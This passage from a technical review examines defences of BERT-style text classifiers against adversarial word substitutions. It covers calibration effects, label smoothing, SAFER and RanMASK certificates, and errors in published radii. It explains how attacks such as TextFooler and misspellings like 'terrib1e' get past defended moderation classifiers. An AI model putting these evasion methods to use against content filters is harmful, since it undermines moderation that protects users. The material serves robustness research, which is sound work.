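| AG News, 10,000 training texts | 32.33% | 10 or 20 | 38.33% |
| AG News, full training set | 29.46% | 1.5 | 29.08% |

The gain on tweets came with a 7-point loss of clean accuracy. On the full AG News training set, every higher temperature made the model less robust, and at temperature 20 accuracy under TextFooler was only 23.50%. Raina and colleagues have no explanation for this exception.

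Raina and colleagues suggest that training at a high temperature helps because an attack has to overcome a wider margin. That cannot be the whole reason, because doubling every score doubles both the margin and the effect of each changed word. A label becomes harder to flip only if the effect of a changed word shrinks relative to the margin. They leave a rigorous explanation to later work.

These results cast doubt on the large lead of the temperature methods in the 2025 benchmark. Wang and Lin trained at temperature 10 and say this corrects miscalibration, but their description of the experiments does not mention recalibrating models before the attacks. Their DeBERTa model gained 46 points under TextFooler on SST-2. Raina and colleagues' recalibrated DeBERTa, trained at the same temperature, gained 4.4 points on similar sentences. The training set-ups differed, so the figures are not strictly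 comparable, but much of the benchmark gain could be an effect of miscalibrated confidence.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing limits confidence during training by changing the target probabilities. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the correct label gets a target of 1 − α + α/K and every other label gets α/K. For two classes and α = 0.45, the targets are 0.775 and 0.225. The loss is then lowest at a margin of 1.24, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows.

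Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned BERT with α = 0.45 and attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset. They averaged three runs and found almost no change in clean accuracy. These are the attack success rates:

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 96.38% | 88.92% |
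| SST-2 | BAE | 57.11% | 53.42% |
| SST-2 | Gradient-based | 98.38% | 82.94% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 88.26% | 77.45% |
| AG News | BAE | 74.83% | 62.82% |
| AG News | Gradient-based | 98.63% | 68.88% |

Label smoothing raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from about 3% to 10% on SST-2 and from 11% to 21% on AG News. It made almost no difference on MR or on SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, it raised the BAE attack's success rate on SST-2 from 60.15% to 65.02%.

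Label smoothing helped most against the attack that uses the model's gradients. Smoothing may have made the gradients less informative, or it may have made the model more robust. Yang and colleagues did not recalibrate the models or test transferred attacks, either of which would have helped distinguish these explanations. They did train models on one dataset and attack them on another, using pairs such as SST-2 and Yelp restaurant reviews. This measures robustness on a new kind of text, but the attacks still used the defended model's confidence.

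Work on images gives a stronger reason for doubt. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that label smoothing generally improved robustness to several attacks on three image datasets. But *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that the protection depended on the attack. Its smoothed CIFAR-10 model kept 74.83% accuracy under a standard 20-step PGD attack but only 0.15% under one that restarted its search from varied points. An adversarially trained model's accuracy fell only from 51.24% to 49.13%. The paper also reports that the smoothed model could not withstand images altered to fool an ordinary model.

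This result does not carry over directly to text, because Fu and colleagues used α = 0.9, twice the value in the BERT experiments, and attacks on images can make tiny changes that have no equivalent in words. It also suggests a limit of recalibration. Label smoothing pushes all training examples towards the same margin, and dividing every score by one number cannot restore the differences this removes. A defence can therefore pass the recalibration test even when part of its score comes from the attack's search failing. Random changes to the input at prediction time can also obstruct the search.

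### Flooding and R-Drop

R-Drop's results on AdvGLUE avoid this problem because the altered texts are fixed, so the defended model's confidence could not have misled the search that produced them. The test works like a transferred attack. R-Drop's average gain with RoBERTa-base, from 24.8% to 31.4%, and its lack of any gain with RoBERTa-large therefore reflect the models' predicted labels rather than the effect of a misled search. A direct attack on a recalibrated R-Drop model would show whether an attacker who adapts to the model can still flip its labels.

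The case for flooding depends much more on confidence, because the gains reported for Flooding-X were measured with direct attacks by programs such as TextFooler. Raina and colleagues did not include flooding or R-Drop in their recalibration experiments. Without recalibrated figures, the rise in BERT's accuracy under attack on SST-2 from 10.8% to 34.9% does not show how much harder its labels became to flip.

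Flooding probably does not create the extreme confidence seen in those experiments. A training loss of 0.05 on every text corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for the correct label, far from both 50.00007% and 99.98%. Ordinary training for ten epochs is more likely to produce extreme confidence. If it does, recalibration might lower the undefended model's accuracy under attack and increase flooding's advantage. But flooding can change confidence by different amounts on different texts, and a single temperature cannot correct for that.

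Liu and colleagues added random noise to word vectors and found that the loss changed least for Flooding-X. But a smaller change in loss can come from lower confidence alone. If noise turns a margin of 4 into −4, the label flips and the loss rises by 4.0 at temperature 1 but by only 0.4 at temperature 10, although the mistake is the same. Counting flipped labels would avoid this problem.

Raina and colleagues recommend temperature recalibration as a minimum for every robustness evaluation. It requires only predictions on labelled validation texts and another run of the attack, with no retraining. Newer attacks would also help but take more work to set up. Wang and Lin noted in 2025 that TextAttack, the library behind many of these results, included only attacks developed before 2021.

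## SAFER: voting over random synonym substitutions

Miscalibrated confidence can make an attack program fail, but it cannot inflate a certificate, because a certificate does not depend on a search. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) published what they believe were the first useful certificates for a text classifier as large as BERT. Their method makes thousands of copies of a text, randomly replaces words in each copy with related words, and returns the label the classifier gives most often. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no combination of replacements from a fixed synonym list can change the result.

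### From a vote to a guarantee

SAFER is a form of randomised smoothing, a method that researchers first developed for images. It starts from an ordinary trained model, the base classifier f. If T(x) is a randomly altered copy of the input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the commonest label:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(T(x)) = c )

Each copy counts as one vote, no matter how confident the model is about it. Changing the softmax temperature doesn't change any votes, so it doesn't affect the certificate.

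The guarantee depends on how much the random copies of two inputs overlap. Suppose an attacker changes x to x′. If the random alterations are large compared with the attacker's change, many of the copies of x could equally well be copies of x′. The base classifier gives a copy the same label whether it came from x or x′, so the two votes can differ only as much as the copies do, and a small difference cannot overturn a vote of 95% to 5%.

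Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact guarantee for images with Gaussian noise. This noise adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the commonest label and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then keeps its label for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

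R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier that would lose the most votes. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary in the space of images, at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length d then lowers the winning share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a change of length 0.5 lowers the share to 0.91 at worst. The share cannot fall to one half until the length reaches 1.16, the certified radius.

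The proof holds for any base classifier, including networks of any size. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. A change of length 1 can move one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or shift 1,000 pixel values by about 3% of the full range each.

The result does not carry over directly to text because changes to words are neither continuous nor limited in Euclidean length (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*). A developer could add Gaussian noise to the word vectors, but a synonym's vector may lie far outside the certified radius. Ye and colleagues therefore use random synonym substitutions as the noise.

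### How many votes are enough

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, because that would mean classifying every possible copy. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample:

1. Classify a few copies, such as 100, and take the commonest label as the candidate.
2. Classify a much larger number of new copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A from that count. The other classes together can have at most the remaining probability.
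4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the label and its certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the winning label may have won the first count partly by chance, and reusing the same copies would count that chance advantage again.

The third step usually uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. The chance that this bound lies above the true p_A is at most α, the error rate the developer accepts. If the candidate gets k of n votes, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of getting k or more votes is exactly α. If all n votes agree, that chance is pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n). With an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 0.993 for 1,000 unanimous votes and about 0.87 for 900 of 1,000 votes.

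Certifying a large radius takes many votes, even when all the copies agree. A unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.933 with 100 copies and 0.99993 with 100,000. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 4σ needs about 100,000 unanimous votes.

Predicting a label without certifying it is much faster. On ImageNet, a prediction from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The procedure returns a label only when the lead is statistically clear, so it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who cannot reverse the result may still be able to force an abstention by bringing the vote close to even. In moderation, someone would then have to decide about the post in another way.

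### Two sets of words

SAFER uses two sets for each word w. The first, the synonym set S(w), contains w and the replacements the attacker may use. Ye and colleagues built it from the published GloVe word vectors, which they adjusted so that words with opposite meanings lie far apart. Two words count as synonyms if the cosine between their vectors is at least 0.8.

For each copy of a text, SAFER independently replaces every word w with a member of its perturbation set P(w), chosen uniformly at random. To build P(w), Ye and colleagues follow chains of synonyms from w to synonyms of its synonyms and so on, and keep the K words most similar to w, with K set to 100 by default. If the chains reach fewer than K words, P(w) contains them all.

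The certificate depends on how much a word's perturbation set shares with those of its synonyms. The overlap of w is the smallest share that any permitted replacement w′ would leave:

o(w) = min over w′ in S(w) of |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)|

For a text of L words, let

q = 1 − o(w₁) × o(w₂) × … × o(w_L)

Ye and colleagues prove that no permitted combination of replacements can change any class's share of the vote by more than q. A random copy of the original text could also have come from the altered text if each of its words belongs to the perturbation sets of both the original word and the word in the same position in the altered text. The probability of this is at least the product of the overlaps. These copies are equally likely under both texts and get the same label, so at most a share q of the votes can differ.

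At worst, the winning class loses q and the runner-up gains q. The label is therefore safe if

p_A − p_B − 2q > 0

If the attacker can replace only R words, the product includes only the R lowest overlaps. Ye and colleagues also show that the bound is the tightest possible given only the vote shares of the two leading classes.

Suppose the text is "The film was dull" and the perturbation sets for "film" and "dull" have 20 words each. The set for "film" shares 19 words with the set for its least similar synonym, and the set for "dull" shares 18 with that of its own. "The" and "was" have no synonyms, so each has an overlap of 1. The product of the overlaps is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so q is 1 − 0.855 = 0.145, and the winning label needs a lead of more than 2q = 0.29.

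The test also has to allow for sampling error. Ye and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than the Clopper-Pearson bound and subtracts the same amount whatever the vote. With their 5,000 votes, two classes and an error rate of 0.01, that amount is 0.046. If "The film was dull" gets 4,000 negative votes and 1,000 positive, the lead is 0.60. Subtracting 0.29 and 0.046 leaves 0.264, so SAFER certifies the label. With 3,300 votes to 1,700, the lead is 0.32 and the result is −0.016, so SAFER does not certify it. The choice of bound makes little difference for a unanimous vote, where Hoeffding's inequality requires q to be below 0.477 and Clopper-Pearson would require q below 0.499.

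Long texts are harder to certify because the overlaps multiply. Once q reaches 0.5, even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify a text. In a perturbation set of 100 words, an incomplete overlap is at most 0.99, and 69 words with that overlap push q above 0.5. SAFER can therefore certify an average IMDB review of 215 words against changes to every word only if most of its words have complete overlap. Overlap is complete for words without synonyms and for words whose chains contain at most 100 words. All the words in such a chain have the same perturbation set, so replacing one with another does not affect the vote.

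### How large the perturbation sets should be

Larger perturbation sets give more words complete overlap, but they also take the random copies further from the original meaning. Ye and colleagues measured both effects on IMDB with a convolutional network (CNN), a much smaller kind of model than BERT:

| Largest perturbation set, K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
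| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With K = 1,000, almost every correct label comes with a certificate, but the network gets a third of the reviews wrong. The base classifier also has to label texts with randomly substituted words, so Ye and colleagues trained it on texts altered in the same way. With BERT, they trained only the top layer this way.

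In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) considered treating all words linked by a chain of synonyms, however long, as one word. Replacing a word with another from its group would then have no effect on the classifier. But with their synonym list, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

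### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues instead use interval bound propagation. For each word, they take the vectors of all permitted replacements and record the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. They then calculate the lowest and highest values these ranges could produce in the next layer, and repeat this for each layer up to the output. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of replacements can change the prediction. The median IMDB review has 10^31 such combinations.

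The ranges often include values that can't occur. Suppose two units in a layer both copy a number x between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the interval calculation treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Later layers start from these ranges and can widen them further.

Ordinary networks are almost impossible to certify in this way, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs to keep the worst-case loss low. On IMDB, this raised a CNN's certified accuracy from 0.1% to 74.2%. The same CNN was 75.0% accurate under a genetic-algorithm attack, so the certified figure is close to the true worst-case accuracy. The training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% and made each epoch take two to four times as long.

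Once the network is trained, the certificates are quick to compute and hold with certainty. Jia and colleagues computed 1,000 of them in 5 seconds, whereas SAFER must classify 5,000 copies of every text.

BERT is too deep for interval bound propagation. If each of its twelve layers only doubled the width of the ranges, the final ranges would be 4,096 times as wide as the first. When Zhao and colleagues tried to certify BERT this way, the ranges became too loose to give a result. Ye and colleagues add that the method needs one vector per word, while BERT splits words into pieces.

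### Results on two synonym lists

Ye and colleagues compared SAFER with interval bound propagation when the attacker may replace every word. With CNNs, SAFER certified 81.16% of IMDB reviews and the better of two interval methods certified 79.74%, a difference of about 18 of the 1,250 reviews tested. SAFER reached 87.35% with BERT as its base classifier, so its larger advantage is being able to use a better model.

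On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, SAFER's certified accuracy was 24.92% and the better interval method's was 14.00%. Both figures are poor. A classifier that always returned the most common label would have a certified accuracy of at least 20%, because no attack could change its answer.

Zhao and colleagues later repeated the comparison with Jia and colleagues' synonym list, which is larger than the one in the SAFER study. They also tested CISS, a method of their own. These are the certified accuracies:

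| Method | IMDB, SAFER's list | IMDB, larger list | Yelp, larger list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, CNN | 79.74% | 68.60% | 83.81% |
| SAFER, BERT | 87.35% | 69.20% | 80.63% |
| CISS, BERT | – | 76.45% | 90.58% |

With the larger list, SAFER's lead over interval bounds on IMDB shrank from 7.6 points to 0.6, and on Yelp SAFER trailed by 3.2 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the chains of synonyms, which connect many unrelated words when the list is long. In their trade-off experiments, making SAFER more robust lowered its clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

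CISS uses a small network to convert the text into a vector, and interval bounds give an upper limit on how far any permitted replacement can move that vector. CISS then adds Gaussian noise to the vector and passes it to BERT. If Cohen and colleagues' radius is larger than the upper limit, the label is safe. The interval calculation covers only the small network, so BERT's depth does not affect the bounds.

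Zhao and colleagues also attacked the models with ASCC, a program that searches for the worst combination of listed synonyms. SAFER's accuracy under this attack matches its certified accuracy to two decimal places on both datasets. Accuracy under a real attack is normally a little higher than certified accuracy, as it was for the other two methods, so these may be the same figures reported twice. If so, the comparison does not show how far SAFER's accuracy under attack exceeds its certified accuracy.

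### Words outside the list

As Li and colleagues objected, SAFER's certificate assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. The defender's list only has to contain the attacker's, so a long enough list could cover many different attackers, but adding synonyms tends to reduce the overlaps or require larger perturbation sets. Much of SAFER's 18-point drop on IMDB in the later test probably comes from the longer list, although the two studies also used different error rates.

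The certificate no longer holds if an attacker substitutes even one word from outside the list. If "terrible" becomes "terrib1e", with a digit in place of the "l", the misspelt word belongs to no chain of synonyms, so its perturbation set contains at most itself and shares nothing with the set for "terrible". The overlap is therefore 0, q is 1, and no vote is large enough to certify the prediction. The smoothed classifier might still give the right label, because the other words also count.

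Real attack programs use substitutions outside such lists, and BERT-Attack does not use a fixed list at all. Ye and colleagues report that TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT to 20.1% accuracy on IMDB and contrast this with SAFER's 87.35%. The guarantee behind SAFER's figure holds against TextFooler only if TextFooler's substitutions all come from SAFER's synonym sets.

The assumption is reasonable where the defender controls the possible changes, for example when testing whether a classifier treats a company's approved terms alike. It is much less reasonable in moderation, where people can type anything. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding the "unknown" symbol to every word's synonym set as a simple first step. RanMASK, a later method, replaces words with a mask symbol instead of synonyms, so it needs no synonym list.

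*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) also uses synonyms but offers no certificate. Its method, DNE, replaces each word's vector during training with a random mixture of the vectors of the word and its synonyms, with weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The paper measures accuracy under two attack programs on 1,000 texts per dataset and compares DNE with adversarial training and interval bound propagation.

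### Several trained classifiers voting together

SAFER and DNE use "ensemble" for predictions on many random versions of a text. In machine learning, the word more often means several separately trained models whose predictions are combined. Both kinds of ensemble can be used together, with a group of trained models as the base classifier in randomised smoothing.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, tested this on images. They trained networks that differed only in their random seeds, averaged their class scores on each noisy copy, and counted the top class as one vote. Averaging steadies the margin between the two leading classes. If ζ is the correlation between the networks' random variations, k networks reduce the variance of the margin to

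(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

of its value for one network. With ζ = 0.5, ten networks reduce it to 0.55 and no number of networks can bring it below 0.5. When the average margin favours the right class, a steadier margin means fewer stray votes and a larger p_A.

On CIFAR-10, using ten networks instead of one raised certified accuracy from 42.2% to 49.8% at a radius of 0.5, and from 22.0% to 29.8% at a radius of 1. The gain was smaller when the networks had been trained with a penalty on inconsistent predictions under noise. At a radius of 0.5, one such network reached 48.8% and ten reached 49.4%. On ImageNet, using three networks with ordinary noise training raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 32.6% to 34.4%.

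Adding networks can help much more than adding votes. For one CIFAR-10 image, Horváth and colleagues estimated that using 50 networks instead of one would increase the expected certified radius by 191%, while taking 50 times as many votes from one network would increase it by 28%. This is because adding networks raises p_A itself, while adding votes only makes the estimate of p_A more precise.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020) give each network a learned weight and calculate that 100 networks would need 10,010,000 evaluations for one image. Horváth and colleagues reduce the computation by stopping early when the first few networks agree or when a small sample settles whether the image can be certified at a chosen radius. With ten networks, this made certification between 10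 and 67 times faster, depending on the radius.

No published work appears to have tested a text certificate that uses several trained classifiers together as its base. SAFER uses one base classifier, as do later smoothing methods for text such as *Text-CRS* (2023) and *CluCERT* (2025). SAFER's proof allows the combination, since the bound holds for any base classifier.

However, the gains might be smaller than on images. Fine-tuned copies of BERT all start from the same pre-trained parameters, so their mistakes may be more correlated than those of networks trained from scratch. A higher p_A also helps less in SAFER. With Gaussian noise, the certified radius keeps growing as p_A approaches 1, but in SAFER the overlaps set a fixed limit. If q is 0.5 or more, no improvement in the base classifier can certify the text.

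## RanMASK: voting over randomly masked copies

Unlike SAFER, RanMASK needs no list of synonyms. It makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words in each copy at random, and classifies each copy from the words that remain. An attacker's replacement for a word has no effect on the copies that hide that word. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2021. They report certificates against changes to any five words for over half of AG News texts, and to any two words for over half of SST-2 sentences. These word counts are probably each one too high, and the calculation behind them uses an average where a proof needs a worst case. Both errors are easy to correct, which makes the certificates sound but smaller.

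### Keeping a few words

The developer sets a masking rate, which determines how many words k to keep from a text of h words. For each copy, the program picks k of the h positions at random, with every set of k equally likely, and replaces the words in all other positions with the mask symbol. Masking 90% of a 40-word news item leaves four words. The base classifier labels every copy, and the most common label is the final prediction.

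The idea comes from work on images. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, removed most of the pixels from each copy of a picture. Black and grey are colours too, so they needed a new way to represent a missing pixel, and they doubled the number of colour channels to do it. BERT and RoBERTa already have a mask symbol and are pre-trained to predict hidden words from the words around them.

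Pre-training hides at most 15% of the word pieces, though, and a model trained only on such texts would do poorly on a 40-word text with just four words visible. Zeng and colleagues therefore fine-tune the base classifier on masked texts. At each step, they randomly mask a batch of training texts at the chosen rate and update the model as usual.

Unlike random replacement, a mask symbol also lets the classifier distinguish the words that come from the input. Levine and Feizi compared their method, which removes pixels, with one that gave most pixels random values. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the median certified radius was 8 pixels with removal and 4 with random values.

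### The bound

Suppose an attacker changes "like" in "I really like the movie", and each masked copy keeps two of the five words. There are ten ways to choose those two positions, and six of them leave out "like". In those six cases the original and the altered text produce the same copy, which gets the same label, so at most four of the ten votes can change.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let H be the set of positions a copy keeps, D the set of positions the attacker changed (at most d of them), and p_c(x) the share of copies of x that the base classifier labels c. Every copy either keeps none of the changed positions (H misses D) or keeps at least one (H hits D), so

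p_c(x) = P(label c and H misses D) + P(label c and H hits D)

The altered text x′ has an equation of the same form. The first term is equal in both, because copies that miss D are identical. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

p_c(x) − p_c(x′) = P(copy of x gets c and H hits D) − P(copy of x′ gets c and H hits D)

The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it gives an upper bound. The remaining term is the probability that H hits D, multiplied by β, the share of those copies of x that get the label c. Of the C(h, k) ways to choose k positions, C(h − d, k) avoid d changed ones, and therefore

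p_c(x) − p_c(x′) ≤ βΔ, where Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

The label c is safe if p_c(x) − βΔ is above 0.5. In practice, a Clopper-Pearson lower bound from a sample of votes replaces p_c(x).

Levine and Feizi set β = 1, the maximum for a probability. With h = 40, k = 4 and d = 5, there are 91,390 ways to choose four positions, and 52,360 of them avoid the five changed words. So Δ = 1 − 0.573 = 0.427, and the winning label needs more than 92.7% of the votes.

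The proof does not depend on what the new words are, so it covers synonyms, misspellings and nonsense. This is RanMASK's main advantage over SAFER.

The length of the text hardly affects how many changes can be certified either. If the program masks 90% of the words, it hides all d changed words in roughly 0.9^d of the copies. That share falls below one half at the seventh change, so even a unanimous vote can certify only about six changes, whether the text is a news item or a long review. Zeng and colleagues certify 11.6% of the words in an average news item, while Levine and Feizi certified 1% of the pixels in a digit. Zeng and colleagues credit their tighter bound for the difference, but most of it comes from dividing by 43 words rather than 784 pixels.

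### How much to mask

A higher masking rate hides more of the attacker's changes, but also more of the evidence the classifier needs. Levine and Feizi's results on images of digits show both effects. When the network saw 20 of the 784 pixels, its accuracy was 90.3% and the median certified radius was 3. With 45 pixels, these rose to 96.7% and 8. With 100 pixels, accuracy reached 98.8%, but the radius fell to 4 because more of the copies included changed pixels.

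Zeng and colleagues tested a range of masking rates with RoBERTa on 1,000 texts from each dataset. They used 1,000 copies to pick the label and another 5,000 to certify it, with an error rate of 0.05, so up to one certificate in 20 may be wrong because of sampling error. The median radius in the next table is the largest number of changed words that the method reportedly certifies for at least half of the texts, counting misclassified texts as failures. The "limit" columns, which are not from the paper, give the largest radius that a unanimous vote could certify for a text of 40 words (AG News) or 20 words (SST-2).

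| Words masked | AG News accuracy | Published median | Limit | SST-2 accuracy | Published median | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | – | – | 0 | 92.4% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 | 91.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 | 84.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 | 83.3% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 3 | 81.4% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 | 49.6% | none | 5 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 11 | – | – | – |

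Heavy masking harms sentiment classification much more than news topic classification. Almost any four words from a sports report may be enough to identify its topic, but the verdict of a short review can depend on one word. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a sentence whose only positive word is "love". Once the masking rate passes 50%, most copies no longer contain that word. At 90%, Zeng's team could not train a working classifier on SST-2.

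Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) retrained RanMASK for *CERT-ED* and found the same contrast in longer texts. With 95% of the words masked, accuracy was 50% on IMDB film reviews, no better than guessing, but 95.6% on a collection of reliable and unreliable news articles, which are only slightly longer. The median certified radius on the news articles was 10.

### One word too many

Several of the published medians are higher than the limit beside them. With 40% of the words masked, a single changed word remains unmasked in 60% of the copies. If the votes from all those copies change, the original label keeps at most 40% of the vote and loses. No value of p_c(x) can therefore certify robustness to one changed word at this masking rate, yet the published median is 1 on both datasets.

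The reason is in the paper's pseudocode, which starts at d = 0, raises d by one for as long as the test succeeds, and returns the first value that fails. That is one more than the last value that passed. If the experiments used the procedure as printed, every published radius is one too high, and the correct medians are four words on AG News and one on SST-2, instead of the published five and two.

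The re-run by Huang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On AG News, they found median radii of 2, 4 and 4 at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, where Zeng and colleagues had reported 3, 5 and 5. Their accuracies were at least as high as the original ones, so a weaker base classifier does not explain the smaller radii.

The error seems to have spread to *MaskPure* (2024), which describes a related defence. It reports the impossible median radius of one word for RanMASK with 40% of the words masked, and claims the same radius for its own method with only 10% masked.

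### An average in place of a worst case

A smaller β makes the bound tighter, and Zeng and colleagues present this as their theoretical advance over Levine and Feizi. But β depends on which positions the attacker changes, which the defender does not know. A certificate has to hold for every choice of positions, so it must use the largest β any choice could produce.

Zeng and colleagues estimate it like this:

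1. Draw a random set of positions and treat them as the changed ones.
2. Mask the original text at random many times, and discard the copies that keep none of those positions.
3. Record the share of the remaining copies that get the label c.
4. Repeat for many random sets of positions, and average the shares.

They did this with 200 sets of positions and 10,000 maskings for each, and the average was almost equal to p_c(x). In all further experiments they used p_c(x) in place of β.

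The agreement was bound to occur because the five positions were chosen at random. A random set of five is equally likely to overlap a copy's four kept words whichever four they are, so discarding the copies without an overlap removes right and wrong votes in the same proportion on average, and the share of right votes stays at p_c(x). The experiment gives no information about the positions an attacker would choose, because attack programs look for the words that matter most.

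The substitution can certify a label that an attacker can flip. In a constructed two-class example, a text has 40 words, and each copy keeps four of them. Five of the 40 words are such strong evidence that any copy containing at least one of them gets the right label. These copies are 42.7% of the total. Of the other copies, 82.6% get the right label, so p_c(x) is 0.427 + 0.573 × 0.826 = 0.90. With β = 0.90, the test gives 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.427 = 0.516, and RanMASK certifies the label against any five changes, although the true β for these five positions is 1. If the attacker replaces those five words with equally strong evidence for the other class, every copy containing at least one of them gets the wrong label. The right label then has only 47.3% of the votes, and the prediction flips.

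In practice the two versions of the test differ by about one word. For the same 40-word text, ignoring sampling error, they require these vote shares:

| Changed words | Δ | Share needed with β = 1 | Share needed with β = p_c(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 0.192 | 69.2% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 0.277 | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 0.355 | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 0.427 | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 0.493 | 99.3% | 98.5% |

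If the corrected median on AG News is four words with β = p_c(x), the proven median is probably three or four. Levine and Feizi always used β = 1, so their certificates don't need this correction.

Zeng and colleagues defend a small β by observing that altered texts are fragile too, because masking a few words of a successful attack often restores the right label. That may well be true, but β concerns copies of the original text. The fragility of altered texts affects the votes that the right label keeps even when a changed word survives masking. These votes probably protect many texts beyond their certified radius, but the proof drops the term for them because an attacker might find changes that leave none.

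A developer could search for the worst positions instead of assuming β = 1, but the gain would be negligible. At a vote share of 0.90, the search could improve on β = 1 by at most 0.043. But a 40-word text has 658,008 sets of five positions. With 5,000 votes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.04 to allow for chance errors across that many sets, which would cancel most of the improvement.

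No later paper appears to have pointed out the problem. MaskPure uses the same approximation. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies random masking to models that rank documents, repeats the reasoning that the few changes that survive masking are usually not enough to fool the model. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) masks each token independently and uses a bound without an estimated factor, so it avoids the problem.

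### When the changed words change the meaning

A certificate means that the prediction will stay the same, even when it should change. Suppose RanMASK labels "The acting was really good" as positive and certifies the label against any one-word replacement. If someone replaces "really" with "not", the label stays positive even though the sentence is now negative.

The preprint by Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) states the guarantee for any replacement of up to d words. The journal article adds the condition that the altered text must keep its meaning. This is a more sensible definition of an attack, but the proof does not use the condition and the smoothed classifier cannot check it, so the certificate also covers replacements that change the meaning.

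With RoBERTa's vocabulary of 50,265 entries, replacing four words in a 40-word text can produce more than 10^23 different texts. Most are gibberish, and some mean the opposite of the original. SAFER's certificates cover far fewer texts, but its synonym list excludes most replacements that would change the meaning.

How much this matters depends on the task. Huang and colleagues observe that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, whereas fake news detection usually relies on features spread across the article. A sentiment classifier that responds correctly to "not" must have a certified radius of zero on the sentence above. RanMASK's poor results on SST-2 are therefore only partly a defect, and a large median radius on sentiment would be suspicious. Developers may not want a large radius in content moderation either, because one word can separate a threat from its denial.

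### Results under attack

Zeng and colleagues also attacked RanMASK with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, again with RoBERTa and 1,000 texts per dataset. To save time, each query used 100 masked copies instead of the 1,000 used for prediction in the certification tests. They combined the results from the copies either by counting labels or by averaging class scores. These are the accuracies under attack, with 90% of the words masked on AG News and 30% on the other two datasets. "Augmentation" means adding adversarial texts to the training set.

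| Dataset | Attack | No defence | FreeLB | Augmentation | RanMASK, averaged scores | RanMASK, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 15.8% | 24.6% | 23.7% | 42.7% | 55.1% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 26.7% | 28.3% | 39.1% | 30.0% | 41.1% |
| AG News | DeepWordBug | 33.0% | 44.0% | 49.7% | 45.4% | 57.5% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 5.4% | 13.9% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 12.9% |
| SST-2 | BERT-Attack | 6.2% | 10.4% | 16.9% | 9.5% | 11.4% |
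| SST-2 | DeepWordBug | 17.0% | 23.7% | 23.5% | 21.1% | 27.5% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 0.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 23.5% | 18.0% |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
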